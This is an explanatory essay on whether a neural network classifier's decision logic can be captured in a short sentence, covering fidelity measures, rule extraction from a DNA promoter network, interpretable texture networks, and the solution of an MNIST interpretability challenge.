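# Can a Neural Network's Internal Logic Be Summarised in a Few Plain Sentences?

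## What a short description of a classifier would have to do

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email "spam" or "not spam", or a photograph of a mole "benign" or "malignant". Many classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A training procedure sets the numbers in that arithmetic, called weights, by repeatedly making small adjustments using examples with known answers. The result is a file of numbers, from a few dozen to billions, that sorts inputs well but contains no description of how it does so.

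People have described in a sentence or two how some neural network classifiers reach their decisions. Such descriptions are attractive because a doctor or a programmer can read one in seconds. Researchers have tried quite different ways of getting them, including a challenge to recover the secret one-sentence rule behind a network's training labels, and language models that read raw weights. To judge whether any of these attempts succeeded, we need to know what the sentence describes and how we could find out that it was wrong.

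### From measurements to a decision

Suppose a clinic wants to sort patients into "healthy" and "ill" from two readings, temperature and pulse. Let *t* be the temperature in degrees Celsius above 37, and *p* the pulse above 70, counted in tens of beats per minute. A patient at 39 °C with a pulse of 90 then has *t* = 2 and *p* = 2. About the smallest network that could do this job has a single neuron in the middle. The neuron multiplies each reading by a weight, adds the results together with a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

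*h* = max(0, 2*t* + *p* − 2)

The network uses *h* to compute one score, called a logit, for each class. In this network the logit for "ill" is *h* and the logit for "healthy" is always 1. The decision depends only on which logit is larger. The patient at 39 °C gets *h* = 4, which is larger than 1, so the output is "ill". A patient at 37.5 °C with a pulse of 75 gets *h* = 0, so the output is "healthy". A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, which are 95% for "ill" for the first patient and 73% for "healthy" for the second.

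Seven numbers determine everything this network does, three in the neuron and four in the two logits. Training changes those numbers but not the layout. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe the usual procedure. The weights start at initial values, a loss function measures how far the outputs are from the correct labels, and an algorithm, usually a form of gradient descent, adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss. The developers then test the network on examples they held back from training. An image classifier is trained the same way, but has millions of weights in many layers.

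### Three things a sentence can be true of

Suppose the clinic's doctor used one rule to label the training patients, calling them "ill" if their temperature was above 38 °C. Suppose too that in all these patients the pulse happened to rise with the fever by ten beats per degree, so that *p* always equalled *t*. The network then sorts all of them correctly, because 2*t* + *p* equals 3*t*, and *h* exceeds 1 exactly when *t* does. Is it true that the network outputs "ill" when the temperature is above 38 °C?

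The sentence describes the labelling rule exactly. It also correctly describes the network's input-output behaviour for patients like those in the training set. But it is wrong about the mechanism, the steps by which the network gets from readings to decision, because the network also includes pulse in the sum. The mistake shows when only one of temperature and pulse is high. A patient at 38.5 °C whose heart medicine holds the pulse at 60 gets *h* = 0 and the output "healthy". Someone who has just finished a run, at 37.5 °C with a pulse of 110, gets *h* = 3 and the output "ill".

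More training on the same patients would not have helped, because any two weights that add up to 3 sort them identically. The two readings are always equal, so each step of plain gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount and the gap between them stays the same throughout training. Stein and Raidl list sensitivity to the starting weights as one reason the learning process is hard to understand, and this is about the simplest example.

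A sentence can also correctly describe a network's output for every input without describing how the network computes it. "Double the temperature excess, add the pulse excess, compare with 3" describes the small network perfectly. A much bigger network could give all the same answers by having one neuron for every pair of readings that can appear on the clinic's charts, each storing the answer for its pair. The sentence would still predict every answer correctly, though nothing inside this network doubles or adds. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, make the general point that two networks can produce the same output with different internal algorithms.

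The clinic's problem arises readily in real training. For *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) made 4,000 images that each held either a star or a moon. Stars always sat in the top right or bottom left quarter, and moons in the other two. At least three rules fit these images: go by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A plain network with three fully connected layers scored 100% in training, but when the researchers scattered the shapes over the whole canvas, its score fell to 51.0%, about what guessing would achieve. The network had gone by location, so "It tells stars from moons" was a false description of it, even though it fit the labels. A convolutional network, a type that applies the same small filters all over an image, scored 100% on both sets. That rules out location for the second network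 but doesn't establish that it used shape, because the stars were still bigger than the moons.

### Fidelity, and how 90% can mean nothing

The natural way to check a description of a network is to measure its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it predicts the network's own output, whether or not that output is correct. Craven and Shavlik's 1990s paper *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* distinguishes fidelity from accuracy, which is agreement with the true labels. Their program, Trepan, builds a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate a network. It makes up inputs, runs the network on them, and grows a decision tree (a flowchart of yes-or-no questions) from the results. Trees with roughly ten questions agreed with their networks on 85.7% of test inputs in a DNA task and 95.9% in a task using congressional voting records.

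Are those good figures? Fidelity alone cannot settle it. Take 1,000 patients, and a network that outputs "healthy" for 900 of them and "ill" for 100. The description "always healthy" has a fidelity of 90% and explains nothing. Here it is beside two invented rivals:

| Description | Matches among 900 "healthy" outputs | Matches among 100 "ill" outputs | Fidelity | Average of the two class rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
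| Always "healthy" | 900 | 0 | 90.0% | 50.0% |
| "Ill" above 38 °C | 860 | 80 | 94.0% | 87.8% |
| "Ill" above 37.5 °C | 790 | 95 | 88.5% | 91.4% |

A first step towards a better measure is to calculate how much of the gap between the baseline and perfect agreement a description closes. The second description closes 4 of the 10 available points, or 40%, which is less misleading than 94%. But the third description scores below zero, although it catches 95 of the 100 cases that anyone would want explained. A better measure therefore also has to correct for unequal class sizes, for instance by calculating agreement within each class and averaging the results, as in the last column. Craven and Shavlik report no constant-answer baseline for fidelity, so their percentages are hard to judge.

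Barez and colleagues define "explanation utility" as the rate at which people correctly predict a model's outputs on new inputs when they have the explanation, minus the rate when they do not. The description "always healthy" scores zero with readers who already know that most patients are healthy. But the baseline varies with the reader, since a nurse, for example, would guess that fever matters before seeing any description.

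### Changing the input, and leaving familiar ground

Checking more ordinary patients would not expose the clinic's mistake, because the temperature sentence has perfect fidelity on them. The mistake shows up in an intervention test. If we hold the temperature at 37.5 °C and raise the pulse from 75 to 110, the output changes from "healthy" to "ill", although according to the sentence it should stay the same.

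Experimenters can also intervene inside the network. Barez and colleagues recommend tests including a necessity test (disabling a component to see whether the behaviour disappears), a sufficiency test (replacing everything else with reference values to see whether the behaviour remains) and an interchange test (copying a component's value from one input's run into another's). They also ask for a comparison with random components of the same size, because damaging any part of a network may do some harm. The interchange test can distinguish the two clinic networks, which no behavioural test on the charted readings could do. In the small network, copying *h* = 4 from the feverish patient's run into the healthy patient's run changes the answer to "ill". The network that stores a table has no combined score to copy.

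Unusual inputs also matter because a description fitted to familiar cases may hold only for those cases. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, to choose the right closing bracket in strings with twenty types of bracket. They then simplified each network by reducing part of its internal computation to as few as four dimensions. The simplified version made nearly all the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training set, but differed from it considerably on new patterns, where the original stayed almost perfect. Another simplification slightly outperformed the original on strings nested more deeply than any in training. A simplified version can therefore make a network look worse or better than it is. A plain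 sentence is a far more drastic simplification than any in that experiment, and there is little reason to expect it to be more reliable on unusual inputs.

The same caution applies to surrogates that copy a network well. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, used distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another. Their network classified handwritten digits with 99.21% accuracy. A decision tree eight levels deep reached at most 94.45% when trained on the true labels alone, and 96.76% when its training targets included the network's predictions. The tree and network must therefore disagree on at least 2.45% of the test digits. Frosst and Hinton also say that the tree "works in a completely different way". Following a digit down the tree shows exactly why the tree chose "3", but gives at best a hint of the network's own reasons. The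 tree's questions are also learned pixel filters, which are not expressed in words.

### Short for whom?

"Has wheels" is a very short way to tell cars from boats, for a reader who has the concept of a wheel. For anyone else, the description must also define a wheel (something round that turns about an axle and that the thing rests on), and a reader who knew only pixels would need a definition so long that it amounted to a classifier itself. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) make the same point in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. Without the word "house", one would have to describe a house every time, and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse" either. They expect networks to have concepts for which people have no word. In one study they cite, researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program AlphaZero and managed to teach them to four top grandmasters. Before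 those lessons, no short sentence could have used the concepts.

A measure of length therefore has to include the reader. Write *f* for the network, *K* for the reader's background knowledge and ε for the share of errors the reader will put up with:

*L*(*f* | *K*, ε) = the length of the shortest description that, given *K*, agrees with *f* on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs

With ε = 0.1, the shortest description that meets the definition in the clinic example is "always healthy", so the definition still has the baseline problem. To avoid this, it needs either an ε well below the share of the rarer class or an agreement score that weights the classes. The definition also covers only behaviour, so a description of the mechanism has to pass the intervention tests as well.

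Theorists have studied close relatives of this quantity. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, measures length by the shortest computer program and proves that anything shorter than the network's own shortest program must differ from the network on some input, because if it agreed everywhere, it would itself be a program for the network. The theorem does not say how many inputs are affected, and requiring agreement on every input is much more demanding than allowing an average error of ε. Rao also treats the choice of programming language as harmless, since changing it alters every length by at most a constant. That is fair for huge programs, but the constant is decisive for a one-sentence description, because it can include the definition of a concept such as "wheel".

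In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) ask how deep a decision tree must be to match a classifier to within ε when its questions have to come from a given stock of simple concepts. One of their examples is a classifier that separates points inside a ball from points outside it. If each question can only ask whether a point lies beyond some cut at right angles to a single axis, there are spreads of data for which no tree gets arbitrarily close. If flat cuts in any direction are allowed, some tree always does, though it may have to be deeper when more of the data lie near the ball's surface. If there is an empty margin around the ball, a fixed depth is enough. If the stock included the question of whether a point lies within the ball's radius of its centre, that one question would be enough. For suitably simple stocks, they prove that every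 classifier is either impossible to approximate arbitrarily closely, possible to approximate but with no general limit on depth, or possible to approximate at one fixed depth whatever the data and the accuracy demanded. That fixed depth may still be large, and a tree a thousand levels deep is not a short description.

### Should one expect short descriptions to exist?

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, give the best-known reason for doubt. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and students understand those lines. After training, the same network consists of millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording place tasks on a scale. Tic-tac-toe is at one end, with 255,168 possible games and a three-rule policy that never loses. Go is far along the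 scale. Even its reasonably probable games number around 10^1600, and its useful rules have a heavy tail, meaning that any small set of them leaves out much of what a strong player needs. Under the definition above, allowing a larger ε therefore shortens a description of Go play very little.

Their explanation is that most of what a trained network holds comes from the world, and much of the world consists of particular facts that can't be derived from a general principle. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, children and clowns often hold them, and a famous song has red ones. A system that knows about balloons has to store these facts. The compact code is therefore not a compact description of the network, because it produces this particular network only when combined with the training data, which nobody can summarise either. Stein and Raidl would add that the training run itself remains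 poorly understood, even though every step can be inspected, so short code does not guarantee that we understand how the weights came about.

The argument has to be made separately for each task, and Lillicrap and Kording grant that people should be good at building models of the world where it is simple. They also allow that someone might yet invent an "intermediate language" in which a trained network could be described compactly. A classifier with two classes and a narrow job might be much closer in complexity to tic-tac-toe than to Go.

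Zachary Lipton's *The Myth of Model Interpretability* (KDnuggets, 2015) argues that people often build complex models precisely to express hypotheses too complicated to specify concisely, and then ask for a short summary. His example is a linear model that predicts diabetes by adding up weighted features. If the model has a handful of features, a verbal summary may give a reasonable picture. If it has a million, with the evidence spread across all of them, a sentence about the most prominent few may not describe it faithfully at all. This does not show that networks in general cannot be summarised, because people may be able to state a rule after training even if nobody could state it before. People often recognise a rule that they could not have written down.

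A contrary expectation is that training tends to find simple rules when simple rules will do. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarises a body of research as showing that, where easier features are enough for correct classification, networks tend to learn those rather than the features that make the object what it is. The star-and-moon network fits this pattern, and its rule can be stated in one sentence. Geirhos and colleagues also cite theoretical work, by De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd among others, arguing that deep networks are biased towards simple functions. Frosst and Hinton give a nearly opposite account, in which deep networks can reach reliable decisions by combining a very large number of weak statistical regularities. In that case, there may be no leading rule to report.

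Even if the bias towards simplicity is real, a rule that is simple for a network may not be simple for a reader. Anyone can name a shortcut like the grass behind a cow. But Geirhos and colleagues also list high-frequency image patterns that are almost invisible to the human eye, and a classifier that relied on one of those could be following a very simple rule that no reader has words for.

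## A DNA classifier built from biologists' rules and turned back into rules

One way to get a short description of a network is to build the network from one. In the early 1990s, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik of the University of Wisconsin built a network that exactly followed rules from the biological literature. They trained it on examples, then translated the trained weights back into rules. If training changed the original rules only slightly, they would still describe most of what the network did.

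Their main task was to recognise promoters, the short stretches of DNA where a protein called RNA polymerase attaches to start reading a gene. DNA is a string written in four chemical letters (A, G, T and C). *E. coli promoter gene sequences (DNA) with associated imperfect domain theory* (Harley, Reynolds and Noordewier, 1990) describes the data set. It has 53 promoters and 53 other sequences, each 57 letters long, which is tiny by today's standards.

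Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, list the 14 rules they started from. A promoter must have a contact region, where the protein attaches, and a suitable conformation (roughly, the right twist in the helix). The contact region needs two sites, about 35 and 10 letters before the start of the gene. Each site can match any of four letter patterns, such as TTGACA for "minus-35" and TATAAT for "minus-10", and the conformation can match any of four others.

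These patterns give the most likely letter at each position, but no position has the same letter in every promoter. The rules required a perfect match, so they rejected all 106 sequences. They were 50% accurate, the same as a rule that always answers "no".

### From rules to weights

Towell and Shavlik's program, KBANN, gives each conclusion in the rules its own unit in the network. Each condition becomes a link into that unit with a large weight, which is negative if the condition must be absent. The unit also has a bias, which here means the total that the incoming signals must exceed to switch it on. Suppose a unit has three conditions with a weight of 4 each and a bias of 10. All three together give 12, but any two give only 8, so the unit switches on only when all three hold. With a bias of 2, it would switch on when at least one holds.

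Each unit's output rises smoothly with its total instead of switching from off to on. The output is 1/(1 + e^−(total − bias)), which in the example is 0.88 for a total of 12 and 0.12 for a total of 8. This smoothness lets gradient descent adjust the rules in small steps. KBANN also adds many links with weights near zero, so that training can bring in letters the rules ignored. Towell and Shavlik point out in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks* that, before training, the network responds exactly as the rules do.

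The starting rules helped, even though they were useless on their own. The data set's documentation reports a test in which each method trained on 105 of the 106 sequences and classified the one left out, repeating this until every sequence had been left out once. KBANN made 4 errors, an ordinary network 8, a pattern-matching method from the biological literature 12 and a decision tree 19. But the trained network had about 3,000 links, with final weights set by training rather than by a person.

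### Reading a rule off a unit

The obvious way to recover rules is to search each unit's links for every set that is enough to switch the unit on. The number of possible sets doubles with each extra link. Even a restricted search produced 322 rules for the promoter network.

Towell and Shavlik noticed that such lists often repeat one idea, "at least M of these N conditions", in many versions, so they searched directly for rules of that form. Here is their procedure applied to an invented minus-10 unit with a bias of 10. Four letters of the pattern have weights of 4.1, 3.9, 3.9 and 4.1, and three other letters have weights of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6.

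1. Cluster similar weights, merging the closest groups until none are within 0.25 of each other. This leaves a strong group of four and a weak group of three.
2. Give every link in a group the group's average weight, here 4.0 and 0.5.
3. Drop groups that don't matter. The strong letters can add up to 0, 4, 8, 12 or 16. The weak letters add at most 1.5, which cannot lift 8 above 10, so they never decide anything.
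4. Freeze the weights and retrain only the biases, to repair any damage. Say the bias moves to 9.8.
5. Write the unit as a rule: it is on if 4.0 × (number of strong letters present) is greater than 9.8.
6. Simplify. Two letters give 8 and three give 12, so the rule is "at least three of these four letters".

Step 3 can remove a group of letters that affects the unit. With a starting bias of 9 instead of 10, two strong letters and all three weak ones would total 9.5 and switch the unit on. The procedure then checks the training examples and drops the weak group anyway if it makes no difference in any of them. The resulting rule can be right about every training sequence but still fail to match the network on a new one.

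### What came back

The extraction produced nine rules, down from 14. They require only the minus-35 and minus-10 sites for a promoter, with no conformation rules. Each site still has four alternative patterns, but most tolerate mismatches. One minus-35 rule requires any three of five letters. A minus-10 rule requires two of three letters and also lists letters that rule the site out, which the biologists' rules did not. One of the original minus-35 patterns (TTG, any letter, then CA) was unchanged.

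Five of the nine rules are still weighted sums rather than plain sentences, because step 6 leaves a rule alone if simplifying it would take more than five separate rules. Towell and Shavlik call the set "somewhat murky", though far clearer than a network with 3,000 links.

Keeping the original names in the rules assumes that training leaves each unit's meaning roughly unchanged. Towell and Shavlik examined trained networks and found that meanings were usually stable. They warn, however, that when the starting rules lack a concept the task needs, training may repurpose an existing unit to represent it, making the old label misleading. The labels in the promoter network look fair because, although training changed what counts as a match, every letter in the extracted minus-35 rules still lies in the minus-35 region.

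The nine rules agreed with the network on 99% of the training sequences. Half the sequences are promoters, so always giving the same answer would have matched the network's only about 50% of the time. On new sequences, the rules' accuracy did not differ significantly from the network's.

The 99% overall agreement is less impressive once split up. When the network was right, the rules agreed with it 98% of the time, and when it was wrong, only 10%. (These two figures should not average to 99%, but the pattern is clear.) The network made few mistakes on these sequences, so the 10% is rough. Still, a list of the correct labels would agree with the network every time it was right and never when it was wrong, and the extracted rules come close to that. They describe promoters well, so they usually match a network that also recognises promoters well, but they would not help anyone predict its mistakes.

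The same thing was easier to see in a made-up task where Towell and Shavlik knew the rule for labelling 432 imaginary figures by features such as head shape and jacket colour. They damaged the correct rule, built a network from the damaged version, trained it and extracted rules. In all but one of the set-ups they plotted, the extracted rules classified every figure correctly after fewer training examples than the network did. So at some stages the extracted rules described the labels correctly but not the network, which still made errors because of stray low-weight links that the extraction deletes.

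Starting from a description could also prevent the network from learning. With a harder labelling rule, 7 of 15 kinds of damage left the network unable to fit even its training examples, although an ordinary network with random starting weights could learn that rule from 47% of the figures.

### One sentence for the promoter data

Ortega, in *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory*, showed that the promoter task can be described much more briefly than with nine rules. Ortega deleted the conformation rules and loosened the rest, leaving a rule that fits in one sentence: a sequence is a promoter if each of its two sites matches a known pattern for that site with at most two letters wrong. Without any training, this rule classified 99 of the 106 sequences correctly, or 93.4%. Allowing one wrong letter gave 73.6%, and allowing three gave 84.9%.

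Nobody measured how often this sentence matches the network, but we can work out a range from the error counts. The sentence makes 7 errors, and KBANN made 4 in the leave-one-out test. Because there are only two classes, they disagree only when exactly one of them is wrong, which must happen on between 3 and 11 sequences. They therefore agree on 90% to 97% of the data, which is very good for one sentence.

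Ortega based both changes on the results of earlier learning systems, including KBANN, and a biologist had supported dropping conformation. Ortega chose the number two after looking at all the data, but choosing it from 85 sequences and testing on the other 21 still gave an average accuracy of 92.5%.

The "M of N" form probably mattered more than the neural network. Baffes and Mooney (1993) added such rules to a program that revises rules without a network, and its results became significantly more accurate on tasks that fit the form. Towell and Shavlik suggest that promoters fit it because hydrogen bonds can form between the DNA and the protein at several places, and the promoter works if enough of them form. If they are right, the description can be short because whether a promoter works depends roughly on the number of bonds.

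The promoters came from a compilation in which the sequences had already been aligned with the expected patterns. Rules that fit these 106 sequences may therefore match the biologists' idea of a promoter more closely than they match real promoters.

The method also worked only on networks that began as rules. Geng, Xing and colleagues (2025) write in *NEUROLOGIC* that most rule-extraction methods still apply only to small, fully connected networks. On one standard benchmark, their method found six clauses, averaging 3.6 conditions each, that matched the network 90.8% of the time.

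### Starting from an algorithm instead

In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) revive the idea of starting from a network that people already understand. They try to keep the network's original description accurate during training, rather than extract a new one afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues distinguish between interpreting an architecture and interpreting particular weights. For the clinic network in the previous section, "It compares a weighted sum of temperature and pulse with a threshold" is what they call a generic interpretation, because it is true whatever the weights are. "It doubles the temperature excess and adds the pulse excess" is a specific interpretation, true only of certain weights. People often design a network so that its layers mirror the steps of a known algorithm and then train it without restriction.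 The layers still mirror those steps, but the weights may no longer correspond to anything in the algorithm. Zhang and colleagues call this the "algorithmic alignment gap".

Their test case is texture classification, and their starting algorithm is the scattering transform. It uses wavelets, which are small filters that respond to ripples of one width and one direction. For an image *x*, two wavelets ψ₁ and ψ₂ and an averaging filter φ, a typical output is

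*S* = | |*x* ∗ ψ₁| ∗ ψ₂ | ∗ φ

where ∗ means sliding a filter across the image. On a photograph of a brick wall, the first wavelet might respond to the thin mortar lines. The bars take the strength of the response and discard its exact phase. The second wavelet then picks up how that strength rises and falls at a coarser scale, such as the spacing between the lines, and φ averages the result over a wide area. A texture looks statistically alike everywhere, so averages over one photograph are good estimates of the properties of the texture in general.

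To check that these averages capture something visible, Zhang and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted its pixels until its averages matched those of a real texture. The new images looked like the same texture in a different arrangement.

They then wrote the transform as a convolutional network, with weights that reproduced it exactly, and added an ordinary linear classifier on top. They first trained only the classifier, then all the weights, including links between channels that the original algorithm doesn't have. In this second phase, they added a penalty that grew as the filters moved away from their starting weights. "Limited distance" thus refers to this penalty, not a hard limit, and one of the three penalty strengths they tried was zero.

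The table gives the percentage of test images each version classified correctly after training on all the available training data.

| Data set | Original algorithm | Tuned, strong penalty | Tuned, no penalty | Same network, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (texture photographs) | 35.4 | 40.8 | 43.3 | 34.1 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 87.1 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 92.0 |
| MINC-2500 (materials) | 40.6 | 50.0 | 57.2 | 55.4 |
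| SuroTex (textures) | 94.6 | 97.6 | 98.9 | 98.8 |

The algorithmic start helps most when data are scarce. With eight or nine training images per class on EuroSAT, the tuned network without a penalty reached 64.8% accuracy, compared with 45.4% from a random start. With all the data, the strong penalty that preserves the interpretation lowers accuracy on every data set, and on three of the four the penalised network does no better than one that started from random weights.

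### Does staying close keep the meaning?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the trained network "roughly retains the interpretation of the initial network". A small distance between the initial and trained weights is not enough to support this conclusion.

How far a unit's weights and bias move is not a reliable guide to how much its rule changes. Treated as a simple switch, the DNA unit with four links of weight 4 computes "at least three of four" when its bias is 8.1. Lowering the bias by only 0.2, to 7.9, changes the rule to "at least two of four". Multiplying all the weights and the bias by ten moves the numbers by more than 80 in total distance but leaves the rule exactly the same.

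The scattering network is smoother than a switch, and Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how far its outputs can move. If no filter moves by more than τ, the outputs change by at most

√*P* · *B* · *L* · τ(1 + τ)^(*L*−1)

where *P* is the number of filter sequences, *L* the number of filters in the longest one, and *B* the largest size of an image. Put in 100 sequences of up to two filters, images of size 1 and a move of 0.1, and the limit is 2.2. But the original outputs for such an image have a total size of at most 1, so the guarantee would allow them to change completely. Guaranteeing a change of at most about 0.1 would take a move of about 0.005. This is a worst case, and real changes may be much smaller, but the proof alone does not protect the interpretation.

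Their main theorem doesn't either. It bounds the gap between training and test error by a quantity that grows with the distance moved and shrinks with the square root of the number of training images. That is a reason to expect good performance on new images, but the bound would apply equally to a stable starting network that nobody could interpret, as long as its weights did not depend on the training data.

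The filters give good direct evidence that the parts are still roughly what they were before tuning. A wavelet's values must average to zero, and the typical tuned filter stayed much closer to a zero average than filters trained from a random start. Tuned filters also stayed closer to the original wavelet family than randomly started filters that had moved equally far. With the strong penalty, their directions and ripple widths hardly changed.

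It is weaker evidence about what the whole network does with the wavelets. One rival design in the same experiments keeps its wavelet filters fixed and learns only how to combine their outputs. It reached 69.6% accuracy on MINC-2500, against 40.6% for the plain scattering transform, so the two must give different answers on at least 29% of the images, even though training left the wavelets unchanged.

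Zhang and colleagues do not report fidelity, which is how often the tuned network gives the same answer as the network it started from. For some data sets, the accuracies narrow the possible range. On SuroTex, the original and the strongly penalised network must agree on roughly 92% to 97% of test images. On DTD, which has 47 classes, agreement could be anywhere from 0% to 95%, because the two networks could be right about entirely different images.

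Even perfect agreement would leave much unexplained, because the starting network was only partly interpretable. The sentence "It measures ripples of various widths and directions, averages them and adds them up with learned weights" describes how the network extracts features, but not what makes a photograph "braided" rather than "woven". That depends on the linear classifier, which learns from the data and which the penalty does not constrain. The same sentence would be true if the classes were completely different, so as an interpretation of the decision it is still generic in Zhang and colleagues' sense.

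The promoter rules explained the decision because Towell and Shavlik read them again after training. The largest change from training was the loss of the conformation rules. This was also the most useful result about the biology, and a penalty on distance would have worked against it. The texture network could be checked in a similar way after training. Zhang and colleagues can already make new images that share a photograph's scattering averages. If the tuned network still relies on those averages, it should usually put the new image in the same class as the photograph.

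## A digit classifier trained on a secret one-sentence rule

Towell and Shavlik already had the biologists' rules when they extracted new ones from their network. In February 2023 Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, set a harder test. He labelled pictures by a secret rule, trained a small network on them, and challenged others to recover the rule from the network. He thought researchers who study how networks work internally had mostly worked on tasks they chose themselves, which made their methods look better than they were.

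The pictures came from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. Casper's rule gave about half of them the label 1 and the rest 0, and a small convolutional network learned to predict the label with 95.58% accuracy on test images. He also published hints, including a statement that the rule "can be described in words in one sentence" and a picture of a handwritten 1, which he said might be helpful.

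### From a V-shaped plot to a handwritten 1

Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn took on the challenge at a hackathon and needed about 24 working hours to get the basic solution. They started with the network's last hidden layer, which has 200 neurons. Each logit is a weighted sum of these neurons' values. They recorded the values for every image and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. Two directions captured roughly 90% of the variation, and when plotted along them, the images formed a V. The images that the network put in class 0 were at the corner of the V and those in class 1 lay along its two arms, so class 1 seemed to contain two different kinds of image.

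To see what the arms represented, the researchers generated the picture that most strongly activated each neuron. For many neurons the picture showed a 1, and for others it showed a 1 with light and dark reversed. Neurons of the first kind made up most of one arm, and neurons of the second kind made up most of the other.

They then plotted Casper's hint picture, and it landed at the very end of one arm. The image furthest along the other arm was a 0, which didn't help them. Then they plotted the negative of the hint picture, and it lined up with the second arm.

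The exact criterion took some trial and error. Let *x*ᵢ be the brightness of pixel *i* in an image and *c*ᵢ the brightness of the same pixel in the hint picture, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their score is

*s* = Σ *x*ᵢ(*c*ᵢ − ½)

The predicted class is 0 if *s* falls in a middle band and 1 if *s* is above or below it. In words, an image belongs to class 1 if it closely resembles either this handwritten 1 or its negative.

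Casper confirmed the answer. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, he describes his own rule, which uses the L1 distance from the hint picture, the sum of the pixel-by-pixel brightness differences. Small and large distances get the label 1, and medium distances get 0. If the hint picture is pure black and white, this rule is the same as the answer he confirmed. Each white pixel then adds 1 − *x*ᵢ to the distance and each black one adds *x*ᵢ, so the distance equals the number of white pixels minus 2*s*. Real digits have some grey edges, so the match is close but not exact.

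No handwritten digit looks much like a white page with a black 1 on it, so the images nearest to that negative are just those with many bright pixels away from the stroke. This is presumably why a 0 was the closest match. A plainer version of the sentence would be: "Take the brightness on the stroke of this 1, subtract the brightness everywhere else, and answer 0 if the result is in the middle range."

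The sentence matched the network's output on 96.2% of images. About 31,000 of the 60,000 images fall in class 1 under the rule, so always giving the same answer would match only about half the time. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn thought the remaining disagreements were plausibly the network's mistakes, since it gets about 4% of labels wrong. If so, the sentence, like the promoter rules, cannot predict the network's mistakes.

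### Swapping values inside the network

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also claimed that 48 neurons detect the 1, 31 detect its negative, and the other 121 do nothing useful. They first tested this by setting neurons to zero, but the test failed because the negative-detectors normally pull the logit difference below zero when they detect nothing. Zeroing them pushed almost every image into class 1. They then disabled neurons by setting each to its lowest value in the data instead. On images resembling the negative, disabling the 31 neurons reduced performance to 50%, or chance, while disabling the 48 had barely any effect. The results were reversed on images resembling the 1.

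Their most demanding test was causal scrubbing, which Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced in 2022. The method replaces values inside the network with values from other inputs, choosing swaps that should make no difference if the explanation is right. It makes all the swaps at once and measures how much of the network's behaviour is preserved. Suppose someone claims that part A of a network only checks whether the first input number is above 3, and part B only checks whether the second is. On the input (5, 6), we can then replace A's value with the one it had on (8, 0), because 5 and 8 are both above 3. We can't take B's value from (8, 0), because 6 is above 3 and 0 is not. If A also depends on, for example, whether its number is odd, some swaps will change the output.

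Under the explanation of the digit network, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn could replace a useless neuron's value with its value from any image. If a 1-detector should be silent, they could use its value from any other image where it should be silent. If it should be active, they could use its value from an image with nearly the same score *s*. With all these swaps, 93% to 94% of the network's answers stayed the same.

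That percentage depends on how specific the explanation is. An explanation that treats every detail as important permits no swaps, so it scores 100%. When Redwood Research tested explanations of a network that checks whether brackets balance, two of their claims together preserved 88% of performance, and adding a third reduced it to 72%. The digit result is strong because its explanation is so specific that it reduces each image to a single number.

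### How much did the hint give away?

Casper later regretted publishing the picture. With its help, one person found the labelling rule by experimenting with the network's inputs and outputs, without looking inside it. Casper is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without the picture, which is plausible, because single neurons had already produced 1s and negative 1s. But they tried the negative because they had the picture, and they knew that a one-sentence rule existed, so they could tell when to stop looking.

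Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, recovered the target without the hint or any images, but only by changing the network. They trained a new one with a bilinear layer, which multiplies pairs of weighted sums together instead of cutting off negative values. Apart from a bias, the difference between its logits has the form

λ₁(*v*₁·*x*)² + λ₂(*v*₂·*x*)² + …

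where each *v* is a pattern of pixels that can be computed directly from the weights. One λ was large and the others were close to zero, and the pattern that went with it was the handwritten 1. Squaring makes the term large if an image matches either the positive or the negative part of the pattern, which is just what the rule needs. That also makes the task unusually well suited to this layer. Two weaker patterns seemed to fit quirks of the training images, and the one-sentence rule leaves them out. The method does not work on Casper's original network.

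### A rule that the network never learned

Casper's other challenge used a one-layer transformer that labels pairs of whole numbers, *x* and *y*, each from 0 to 112, as 0 or 1. He trained it on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it labels 98.6% of all pairs correctly. The hidden rule this time was a short program rather than a sentence. The program adds and subtracts points depending on which side of two curves the pair lies, adds a jagged term that depends only on *x*, makes one more correction, and outputs 1 unless the total is negative. The labels form irregular horizontal bars cut by curves when drawn as a grid with a row for each *x*.

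*Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* (Heimersheim, posting as StefanHex, 2023) reported that the two researchers had worked out how the network labels its inputs but had not found the program. In their account, the network stores a number for each value of *x* and another for each value of *y*, adds the two, and compares the total with a threshold. It does the same with a second set of stored numbers, and outputs 1 only if both totals pass. This simplified version matched the real network on 91.5% of (*x*, *y*) pairs, and about 94% of answers survived causal scrubbing of the final steps.

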